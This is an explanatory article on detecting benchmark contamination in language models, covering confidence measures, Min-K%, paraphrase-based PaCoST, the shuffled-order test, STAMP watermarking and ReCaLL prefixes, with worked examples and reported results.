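# Detecting benchmark contamination in language models from confidence shifts on in-context examples, and how such detectors are tested

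## What contamination is and how a model's confidence in a text is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers, used to score such programs. A benchmark is contaminated when its items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. People use benchmark scores to estimate how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind. Contamination makes this estimate unreliable because the model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for benchmark items. Some detection methods instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to the benchmark's text as indirect evidence of contamination.

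The GSM8K benchmark contains grade-school math word problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Each question or task is called an item. Benchmarks often have a training split, which developers may use freely, and a test split, which is used to compute the score. Exposure means that an item or dataset was in a model's training data, whether or not it raised the model's score.

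Contamination can raise a model's benchmark score substantially. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave test questions to four public base models (models without instruction tuning or other later training) and let them keep generating after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce, word for word, other test items that were not in the input. The researchers recovered 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K this way, counting only complete matches of question, options and reference answer. When they marked every recovered item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's drop is probably larger than the effect of contamination, since the model might have solved some of the recovered items without having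 seen them in training.

Recitation of this kind is usually strong evidence of contamination, but WinoGrande is one exception. The benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word, and all four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, most likely because a model with one twin in its input can generate the other. The absence of recitation is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, since its developer may have trained it on items that it cannot reproduce in full. Detectors based on probabilities are meant to identify such cases.

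### Forms of exposure

Verbatim copies are the simplest case and are easier to filter out of a corpus than paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for training texts that share no long string with a test item but teach its solution, which they call semantic duplicates. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a differently written function that does the same job. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

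The same team then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of training, so exposure to some items can inflate the score on others in the same benchmark. Training on the non-duplicate corpus texts most similar to MuSR barely changed accuracy, which is a reason to count only duplicates and close variants as contamination, not every text on the same topic.

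Exposure may also cover only part of an item. In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a few reasoning questions in several ways. One run trained the model to predict both the question and the answer, another only the answer when given the question, and a third only the question. Accuracy rose in the two runs that trained it to predict the answer, while the probabilities it assigned to the question's wording rose in the two that trained it to predict the question. A detector that uses only the question's probabilities therefore misses answer-only training, a common format for instruction tuning, and flags question-only training, which did not improve accuracy.

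Many other kinds of related text can also expose a model to a benchmark. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), solution fragments, records of discussions, synthetic data and samples distilled from other models can still point toward an answer after a developer has deleted the original questions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) add benchmark descriptions and solution templates in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation problems, and recommend that an audit state which kind of exposure it looked for. Two detectors can disagree about a model simply because they respond to different kinds of exposure.

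### From token probabilities to confidence

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. A chatbot uses these probabilities to generate text. A tester can instead give the model a finished text and read off the probability it assigned to each token in it.

Take an invented text of four tokens, "Rain fell all night", and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

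| Token | Probability given the preceding tokens | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| fell | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| all | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| night | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The logarithms sum to about −9.90, and dividing by four gives −2.48. This is the average log-likelihood of the text, and it is what "confidence" means in this field, unless an author defines the word otherwise. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

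confidence(x) = (1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The value is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean higher confidence. Averaging keeps long texts from looking less probable than short ones merely because each additional token lowers the sum. Reversing the value's sign gives the average loss, here 2.48. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 11.9, which can be read as the average uncertainty of choosing among about twelve equally likely tokens.

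All this requires only the token probabilities, not the model's weights or its training corpus, an arrangement often called grey-box access. Anyone can obtain the probabilities from a model with downloadable weights. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that if a service returns only generated text, a tester could still estimate the probabilities by querying it many times, though the estimates would be noisier.

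### Why high confidence alone proves nothing

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so text it has seen tends to get high confidence. Plenty of unseen text does too. Yax and colleagues give the example of asking for the next character in the sequence 17817817817817817. Many models will assign "8" a very high probability, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the question was in their training data.

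In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and ranked them by perplexity, hoping that the most probable ones would be memorized training text. Many of the most probable samples just repeated a single phrase or listed the numbers from 1 to 100. Of the samples they inspected under this ranking, only 9% or 3% were memorized, depending on how they had generated them.

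Three simple scores from this line of work serve as baselines for later detectors. The simplest is the average loss, where a low value counts as a sign that the model was trained on the text. This score corrects only for the text's length.

Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on a text raises the probability of such words. They chose k = 20, but a four-token example is easier to follow with k = 50. "Rain fell all night" then scores −3.80, the average of −4.61 and −3.00. A text of four tokens that each have probability 0.084 has the same overall confidence of −2.48, but its Min-50% score is also −2.48,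 so it looks more like a seen text. The method is meant to keep easily predicted tokens from hiding an outlier in the average. It does not help with text that is easy to predict throughout, such as a counting sequence, which has no outliers even when unseen.

The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Carlini and colleagues chose it because repetitive text compresses to a very small size. Suppose two passages of equal length both have a loss of 0.5. One is a repeated phrase that compresses to 20 bytes, and the other is ordinary prose that compresses to 140 bytes. Their scores are 0.025 and about 0.0036, so only the prose, with the lower score, remains suspicious. The score corrects for repetition but does little to correct for sentences that are predictable from general knowledge, because zlib exploits repeated strings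 and has no information about the world.

### Comparing a model with itself

A more thorough correction requires estimating how hard the text is for a model that has not seen it. A second model can serve as the reference, and Carlini and colleagues used smaller versions of GPT-2 for this. But a good reference model needs training data from the same source as the tested model's data, and Shi and colleagues object that outsiders do not have that source and could rarely afford the training.

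The detectors in later chapters use the model under test as its own reference. They measure its confidence in a text, change the input, and measure again. The change may be a paraphrase, a new order of the items, or some text placed in front. The confidence shift is the confidence after the change minus the confidence before it. If adding a sentence in front of "Rain fell all night" raises the confidence in those four tokens from −2.48 to −2.10, the shift is +0.38. One of the scores listed by Carlini and colleagues is an early version of this method. It compares a text's perplexity with that of the same text in lower case, on the idea that a model's confidence in a memorized passage depends on the exact capitals.

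Subtracting a model's confidence in a paraphrase from its confidence in the original text cancels much of the effect of the text's easiness, because an easy text is easy in both measurements. Some of the effect can remain, since a paraphrase may use rarer words than the original, which lowers the model's confidence whether or not it has seen the original.

Language models tend to predict text better when their input includes examples, even though their weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. For instance, a model gives "Egypt" a higher probability after "Paris: France. Rome: Italy. Cairo:" than after "Cairo:" alone. CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method by Zawalski and colleagues, builds on the observation that examples from the same dataset improve predictions less, or even make them worse, when the model has trained on that dataset.

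### How to tell whether a detector works

Item-level detection tests whether the training data contained one item, such as the GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. Dataset-level detection tests whether it contained GSM8K as a whole. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) explain that detection moved to whole datasets because single items are noisy, and many have a low loss even if the model never saw them. Combining items helps because weak signals add up. Suppose some sign appears in 55% of seen items and 50% of unseen ones. Checking one item for it reveals little, but over 1,000 independent items the expected count is 550 if the items were seen and 500 if they were not, and chance typically moves such a count by only about 16.

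The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen seen case scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. If two seen datasets score 90 and 60 and two unseen ones score 70 and 20, the seen dataset scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 50%. Comparing one method's AUC over datasets with another's AUC over single items cannot show which method is better, because the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

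Deciding whether a model is contaminated also requires a threshold. With the threshold at 65 in this example, the unseen dataset at 70 is a false positive (a clean model reported as contaminated), and the seen dataset at 60 is a false negative (missed contamination). Raising the threshold to 80 removes the false positive but not the false negative. A test's power is the chance that it reports contamination when it is present. AUC does not determine where to set the threshold, but an auditor who faces a single model with an unknown corpus must choose one.

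These figures mean little if the seen and unseen texts also differ in topic, style, date or difficulty, which is called a distribution shift. WIKIMIA, the test set that Shi and colleagues built for Min-K%, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events in 2023 or later. A score that only responded to recent names and events would do well on it.

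The safeguard is a matched clean reference, a set of unseen items that nobody can distinguish from the suspect items by their text alone. If the makers of a benchmark write 2,000 questions, publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest private, the private half can serve as the reference. A difference in the model's behaviour between the halves then suggests that it has seen the published questions. Few benchmarks have such a reference. Zarzecki and colleagues warn that a benchmark's own training and test splits may differ in distribution, so one cannot automatically serve as the reference for the other. For GSM8K, Scale AI later wrote GSM1K, a new set of questions matched in style and difficulty. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that even this careful work does not guarantee that every tested model had not already seen the new questions.

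### Models with public training data

Computing an AUC requires knowing which texts a model was trained on, so most tests use only a few suites of models whose makers publish the training corpus.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, the most common test bed, at the research group EleutherAI and partner institutions. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Every model received its data in the same order, and the team released 154 snapshots of each model saved during training. The Pile holds 334 billion tokens, but the models trained on the original version processed only about 300 billion, so a text can be in the Pile even though those models were never trained on it. Researchers can check whether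 a text was used by rebuilding the exact sequence of training batches with the released tools.

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allen Institute for AI's models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and their corpus, Dolma. Web pages make up about four fifths of Dolma's 2.7 trillion tokens, and the rest is code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. Here too, the training run used a sample, of about 2 trillion tokens, and researchers can reconstruct each batch from the released files.

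Its successor OLMo 2, which Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) present in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and has a more modern training process. Training starts with a main pass over web text, continues with a shorter stage on selected material, and ends with post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The published list of sources for the shorter stage includes the training split of GSM8K, so researchers can use OLMo 2 to test whether a detector can tell exposure to one split of a benchmark from exposure to another, which they cannot do with the Pile.

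Even publicly documented training data needs to be checked for contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, and has since corrected the error. The safest basis for labeling a text "unseen" is a publication date later than the training corpus, but a later date is itself a distribution shift.

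## Comparing benchmark questions with paraphrases, and their order with shuffled orders

Two earlier detectors use a model as its own reference by comparing its responses to the original benchmark and an altered version. PaCoST (Paired Confidence Significance Testing) rewords each question and compares the model's confidence in its answers to the two versions. The order test keeps the wording but shuffles the questions. Both produce a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model had never seen the benchmark. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The p-value is valid only if an unexposed model would respond similarly to both versions, and later work has cast more doubt on that assumption for paraphrases than for shuffled orders.

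### PaCoST

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) designed *PaCoST* to detect contamination even when a developer has trained a model only on a benchmark's answers. PaCoST therefore measures the model's confidence in its own answer instead of the probabilities of the question's words.

A separate model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, first rephrases every question under instructions to keep the meaning and all the numbers. The tested model then answers both versions. In a further query, it receives each question with the answer it gave and judges whether that answer is correct, replying only "Yes" or "No". The probability it assigns to "Yes" is its confidence, a measure known as P(True). In one of the paper's examples, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the concentration at which phosgene gas becomes dangerous, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92.

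P(True) lies between 0 and 1, unlike the average log-probability of a text. Zhang and colleagues chose it over the probability of the answer itself because, after fine-tuning, Llama gave its chosen option a probability of around 0.99999 whether or not the option was right.

The last step is a paired t-test. For each item, the tester subtracts the P(True) for the rephrased question from the P(True) for the original. With n items, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s of the differences,

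t = d̄ / (s / √n).

Suppose a tester scores 400 items, and the differences in confidence average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√400 = 0.0075, so t is about 2.67. The p-value is about 0.004, and PaCoST reports contamination. With 100 items and the same average and standard deviation, t would be 1.33 and the p-value about 0.09, which is not significant. Pairing each question with its paraphrase removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. The test is one-sided, so only higher confidence on the originals counts as evidence.

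To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP came out after both of the models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on the answers to 1,000 of the biology questions and held out 400 other WMDP questions. They then ran PaCoST on the fine-tuned and the original models, with these p-values:

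| Questions tested | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned Mistral | Original Llama | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trained | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 500 trained | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 100 trained | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 400 held out | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 200 held out | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 100 held out | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

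All six tests of a fine-tuned model on its training questions were significant, and none of the other 18 were. The size of the p-value is less stable than whether the result is significant. Mistral's p-value was lower with 500 questions than with 1,000, and repeating the Llama test with five random seeds gave p-values from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues then applied PaCoST to ten open models, which they did not name in the results. They used 400 questions from each of six benchmarks: the easy and challenge sets of ARC (school science questions), MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description), WinoGrande and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, 24 gave significant results, against about three expected by chance. Nine of the ten models had at least two significant results, and every benchmark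 had at least one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks they tested are suspect.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for 24 significant results. Seven remain significant even if the threshold is divided by 60 to account for the number of tests. It is less clear that exposure caused the differences.

### Confidence shifts without exposure

A machine paraphrase may be less natural or less clear than a question that a benchmark's makers wrote and checked, and this alone could lower the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of the WMDP paraphrases. The annotators accepted about 90%, and the rest either changed the meaning or repeated the original.

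The best reply to this objection is that the two original models in the table received the same questions and showed no significant loss of confidence on the paraphrases, so poor paraphrasing alone does not explain the fine-tuned models' results. But this control covers only one benchmark and two models, and the repeats with other random seeds suggest that wording does matter. In those repeats, the original Llama's p-values ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. A value close to 1 in a one-sided test means that the difference runs clearly in the other direction, so this unexposed model was more confident on the paraphrases, which the same kind of model had written. Such a bias makes contamination harder to find on WMDP, but on another benchmark it could run in the opposite direction and look like contamination.

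Machine paraphrases are easy to tell apart from the originals. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, trained a simple classifier to do this using only which words a text contains. Its AUC was 83% or 84% on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and GSM8K, and 66% on TriviaQA. They also point to earlier findings that language models favour machine-written text, which fits the Llama result. Because their wording differs, the paraphrases are not a matched clean reference, although this does not prove that a model's confidence differs between them and the originals.

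A test on new questions gives more direct evidence. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) updates MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images, with new questions that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote from recently uploaded pictures. Liu and colleagues ran PaCoST on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is older than both of those models and so cannot have trained on the new questions. Its average P(True) was still 0.006 higher on the new questions than on their paraphrases (p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶), compared with a difference of 0.0118 on the old benchmark. Liu and colleagues take the smaller shift as a sign of weaker memorization and call PaCoST a proxy, not a definitive detector. By PaCoST's own rule, however, the new questions count as contaminated, most likely because of the paraphrasing.

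A shift of 0.006 is tiny, and the test could detect it only because there were about 5,900 questions. It could still matter in smaller samples. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so with 400 questions the expected t is about 1.2, and t would exceed the threshold of 1.65 by chance in roughly a third of tests. If all 60 combinations in the PaCoST study had a bias this large relative to the standard deviation, around 19 would be significant without any exposure. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the bias for those models and benchmarks. A bias this small also would not produce the lowest p-values in that study, such as 3 × 10⁻¹³ for one model on HellaSwag.

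HellaSwag seems unusually sensitive to rewording. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. According to Opoku and Banahene (2026), who cite that work in *CleanScore*, the clean base models were about 21 percentage points more accurate on the original HellaSwag items than on the paraphrases. PaCoST measures P(True) rather than accuracy and used different paraphrases, but a gap this large in clean models makes HellaSwag a poor basis for PaCoST's strongest result.

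Opoku and Banahene tried to measure the effect of rewording directly. They wrote 60 math problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, each in an original form and two rewritten ones, so prior exposure could not explain any difference in a model's accuracy between the forms. For most of the five models they tested, the difference was within about three percentage points. But when they scored the science questions by the letter the model generated, two models did 8.8 points better on the original form, a statistically significant difference. They found no significant difference when they scored the same questions from the probabilities of the options. With only 40 questions these figures are rough, but they suggest that the size of the bias depends on the model and the scoring method as well as on the paraphrases. An auditor would therefore have to measure it again for each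 test.

They also ran a paired confidence test in the style of PaCoST on the same five models, using 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge and measuring confidence by log-probabilities. The test flagged one of the ten model-benchmark combinations, which is well within the range of chance. The flagged combination was Phi-3-mini on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy was practically the same on the original questions (59.5%) and the rewritten ones (59.8%).

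### Contamination that carries over to paraphrases

The opposite error is also likely, because training on a question can raise the model's performance on a paraphrase of it, and the comparison then subtracts part of the effect it is meant to detect. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K items, with four random seeds each. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording, relative to items they had not leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore detect only about six points of the effect. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with an uncertainty interval from 50% to 113%.

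PaCoST compares confidence, so this percentage does not apply to it directly. But Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with a simpler version that asked the model to judge the reference answer instead of its own. This version did not detect the contamination in the fine-tuned Llama. They suggest the model had learned the correct answers well enough to recognize them after either wording of the question.

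If a developer trains on paraphrases of the test questions, the comparison can show a gap in the opposite direction. Xiao and Cheng examined models trained on a paraphrased test set. Relative to a clean base model, these models did 9.1 percentage points better on the paraphrases than on the original wording. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated questions instead revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33.4 points.

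Rastogi and colleagues tested PaCoST on much weaker exposure. They continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens of web text containing 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, with each item appearing once. PaCoST detected TriviaQA (p = 0.0016) but missed ARC-Challenge, MMLU and GSM8K (p between 0.19 and 0.33). Dataset inference, a competing method that pools several confidence scores over a dataset, detected two of the four when given unseen items from the same benchmarks for comparison. P(True) may work poorly on Pythia 1B because the model solves under 2% of GSM8K and its judgments of its own answers may be close to noise.

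Their own method, STAMP, did detect all four, with p-values of 0.0007 or lower. It removes the mismatch between human and machine wording by producing every version the same way. Before releasing a benchmark, its makers have a language model write several paraphrases of each item, publish one at random and keep the others private. Each version carries a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words determined by a secret key. Later, a paired t-test checks whether the published versions are more predictable to a suspect model than the private ones. The word-based classifier could barely tell these versions apart, with AUCs between 51% and 57%, and STAMP gave no false positives on models that had not seen the items. Even without watermarks it detected all four benchmarks, though with higher p-values. The private paraphrases are a matched clean reference, but a benchmark's makers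 have to prepare them before publication, so the method cannot be used on benchmarks that are already public.

### Familiar questions and confident answers

PaCoST uses the paraphrase to separate confidence that comes from training on an item from confidence that comes from being able to solve it. LogProber, by Yax and colleagues, instead measures how well the model predicts the question, without using the answer. It tracks the running total of log-probabilities through the question. If the model has memorized the text, it assigns the later words probabilities close to 1, so the total soon levels off. This happens with a well-known translation of the first line of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, but not with a rewording that has the same meaning. LogProber computes a score from the shape of the running total's curve, and scores below 1 suggest that the model was exposed to the question.

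Yax and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 MMLU test questions with their answers, repeating each 100 times, and held out another 100 questions. They compared LogProber with CDD, a detector that generates several answers to a question and treats close similarity among them as a sign of contamination. CDD flagged both groups of questions, even for a version of the model trained on neither. A strong model tends to give the same answer repeatedly to any question that is easy for it. LogProber separated the two groups, though 100 repetitions is unusually many. Yax and colleagues expect CDD to do much better when a model is trained only on the answers, a case LogProber misses. They recommend using both kinds of detector, because a model that predicts a question poorly but answers it with great confidence may have trained on the answer or may just be good at the task.

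### The order test

The order test also checks for familiarity with the benchmark's text, but it needs neither a paraphrase nor a threshold for how predictable a question should be. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a benchmark usually circulates as a file with its items in a fixed order. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order was equally likely to become the published one. Under this assumption, a model that has not seen the file may still assign higher probability to some orders, such as those that put near-duplicates side by side, but the published order is no more likely than any other to be among them. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, in which case it will assign higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

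In the basic version, the tester joins the items into one long text in the published order, records its log-probability, and repeats this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log-probability) / (m + 1).

If 3 of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, p is 4/100, or 0.04. For an unexposed model, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it ranks fourth or better exactly 4% of the time. This holds regardless of the model's ability or the benchmark's difficulty, because every version contains the same items in the same words.

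This version needs many shuffles to give strong evidence, because with 100 of them the p-value cannot fall below about 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that cuts the file into blocks of neighbouring items, for example 50 blocks of 20, and shuffles only within each block. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. The p-value is approximate and needs enough blocks to be reliable, but it can become extremely small. The published order also only needs a higher log-probability than the average shuffle, rather than nearly all of them.

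To see how much exposure the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. They shuffled each test set beforehand, so that exchangeability held by construction, and inserted between 1 and 100 copies of it. The test missed the three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, but gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower for all seven that appeared ten times or more. In a further run with 1, 2, 4 and 7 copies, detection became reliable at about four, although the test found some sets that appeared only twice.

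Oren and colleagues also applied the test to LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Excluding MMLU, one of 28 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. They regard that result, 0.001 for Mistral on the easy ARC questions, as borderline given the number of tests. PaCoST's 24 out of 60 is a much larger share, but the difference does not show which method is right. The sets of models differed, and PaCoST can respond to answer-only training, while the order test responds only to repeated copies of the file. The paraphrase bias may also explain part of the gap.

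The test can give false positives when a benchmark's published order is not arbitrary, as happened with MMLU. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for GPT-2 or for BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature. Neither model could have seen MMLU, so something in the order of those files must make the text more predictable. After removing them, Oren and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which they treat as a hint of contamination, not as proof. Benchmark makers could prevent this problem by shuffling their items before release and stating that they had done so.

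*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) later used the test to screen 14 models on four benchmarks before an experiment, and flagged OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three flags in 56 tests. OLMo's training corpus is public, so searching it for the TruthfulQA file could show whether this flag is correct.

### Exposure without the published order

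A model can be trained on every item of a benchmark without seeing the items in their published order. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 test questions for ten passes and shuffles them before each pass. The model then has no way to learn that question 2 follows question 1. Rastogi and colleagues note that even when the file is intact, the test assumes that training processed large parts of it together in one stretch of text. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds that the test also misses items that enter the training data as paraphrases, in a different file format or one at a time. These routes are common, since benchmark questions quoted on web pages are scattered and instruction tuning usually treats each question as a separate example.

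A non-significant result therefore shows little more than that the training data did not contain many verbatim copies of the file. A significant result is much stronger evidence, if the published order was random. Opoku and Banahene recommend the order test to auditors who want positive proof of contamination, because it only makes an assumption about how someone assembled the file. A test based on paraphrases relies on the less plausible assumption that each paraphrase is exactly as easy for the model as the original.

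Oren and colleagues released their deliberately contaminated models so that others could try to detect exposure to fewer copies of a test set. Detectors that examine a model's internal activations have had little success on these models. Braun reports that one such detector reached AUCs of 54.0% and 51.9% for test sets that appeared once and twice, barely better than guessing. Braun's own method found no contamination in the models either. One result first looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction for differences between the two sets of text.

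A single copy can leave a detectable trace, as STAMP found in a model of similar size. The training set-ups differed, so the results are not directly comparable. STAMP also had private versions of the same items, written in the same way as the published ones, which most existing benchmarks lack.

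## Placing text known to be unseen before a single item: ReCaLL

Unlike PaCoST and the order test, which alter the benchmark, ReCaLL (Relative Conditional Log-Likelihood) leaves the suspect text unchanged and places other text in front of it. *RECALL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The added text, or prefix, is a series of passages that the model cannot have seen, for example because they are newer than its training data. Such a prefix tends to lower the model's confidence more in seen texts than in unseen ones.

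For a text x and a prefix P, the score is

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x given P) / LL(x).

LL(x) is the model's confidence in x alone, and LL(x given P) is its confidence in the same tokens when P comes first. Both numbers are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix lowered the confidence. Take two invented items:

| Item | Confidence alone | Confidence after the prefix | Confidence shift | ReCaLL score |
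|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | −2.0 | −2.4 | −0.4 | 1.20 |
| Unseen | −3.0 | −3.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 |

The seen item gets the higher score. An unseen item can score below 1 if the prefix makes it easier to predict.

Because ReCaLL divides the two log-likelihoods instead of subtracting them, the same drop gives a higher score to an item that starts closer to zero. A drop of 0.3 gives a score of 1.15 to an item that starts at −2.0, but only 1.10 to one that starts at −3.0. The ratio therefore corrects only partly for how easy a text is, and an easy unseen text that falls from −1.0 to −1.2 scores 1.20, the same as the seen item in the table.

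### The original test

Xie and colleagues ran their main test on WIKIMIA, using six models with 1.4 to 66 billion parameters. WIKIMIA's seen texts come from old Wikipedia articles, and its unseen texts describe later events. They drew 12 unseen texts at random from the test set, removed them from the evaluation, tried prefixes made of 1 to 12 of these texts, and reported the best result for each model.

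ReCaLL's average AUC was between 90.0% and 91.3% for the three text lengths in WIKIMIA. The next best method, Min-K%++, reached 75% to 76%. It refines Min-K% by comparing each token's log-probability with those of the alternatives at the same position. The plain average loss reached 64% to 68%. In a separate test on Pythia 12B, a prefix of one unseen text was enough for ReCaLL to beat the baselines.

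Most of this advantage disappeared on MIMIR, a test set that takes its seen texts from the Pile's training data and its unseen texts from the Pile's held-out data, so the two groups are much more alike in date and topic. In the harder version of MIMIR, ReCaLL's average AUC ranged from 53.3% to 56.5% across five sizes of Pythia, one or two points higher than with average loss.

### Why seen texts might lose more confidence

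Xie and colleagues start from earlier research suggesting that examples in a model's input act somewhat like a short round of training. They hypothesize that a prefix of unseen text changes the model's predictions of what comes next. This would worsen predictions more for a memorized text than for an unseen one, which is unfamiliar to the model whatever comes before it. They say that the method still lacks a theoretical analysis.

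A simpler possibility is that a prefix raises the model's confidence in similar texts and lowers it in dissimilar ones. In WIKIMIA, the unseen prefix and the unseen targets are both about recent events, so the prefix would raise confidence in the unseen targets relative to the seen ones even if training had left no trace of the seen ones.

Xie and colleagues built prefixes from several sources, all newer than the training data of Pythia 12B. New Wikipedia passages gave AUCs of 83% to 87%, close to the 88% or 89% with the original prefix. With arXiv papers the AUC was 72% or 73%, and with GitHub text it was 69% to 72%, no better than Min-K%++ without any prefix. The prefix evidently must resemble the target as well as be unseen. The training explanation could still hold, since an unrelated text might also teach the model little that is relevant. But a classifier that used only the words of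 the texts separated the two WIKIMIA groups even better than ReCaLL did, so differences between the texts could account for the whole result.

### Doing without known unseen texts

Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, object that ReCaLL's prefix requires test items already known to be unseen. An auditor may not have any. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) raises the same objection to the ReCaLL code distributed with MIMIR and therefore excludes the method from its comparison.

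Xie and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked GPT-4o to imitate a mixture of seen and unseen items, and using its output as the prefix still gave AUCs of 85% to 90%. Kim and colleagues reply that these imitations are also based on unseen items from the test set.

To measure how much the prefix matters, they ran ReCaLL on WIKIMIA with 12 prefix texts drawn from different groups. These are the average AUCs over six models:

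| Source of the prefix | Short texts | Medium texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known unseen items | 87.5% | 88.9% | 78.7% |
| Any items, at random | 68.9% | 73.5% | 66.3% |
| Known seen items | 24.1% | 25.1% | 43.8% |
| No prefix (Min-K%++) | 75.0% | 75.6% | 75.1% |

An auditor who doesn't know which items are unseen would do better with Min-K%++. The AUC of 24% in the third row also fits the original explanation poorly. It means that unseen texts now tend to score higher than seen ones, whereas Xie and colleagues had found that a prefix of seen texts changes little. This reversal would be expected if the model simply predicts each group less well after a prefix that resembles the other group. However, Kim and colleagues found AUCs near 50% when the prefix was a single seen text.

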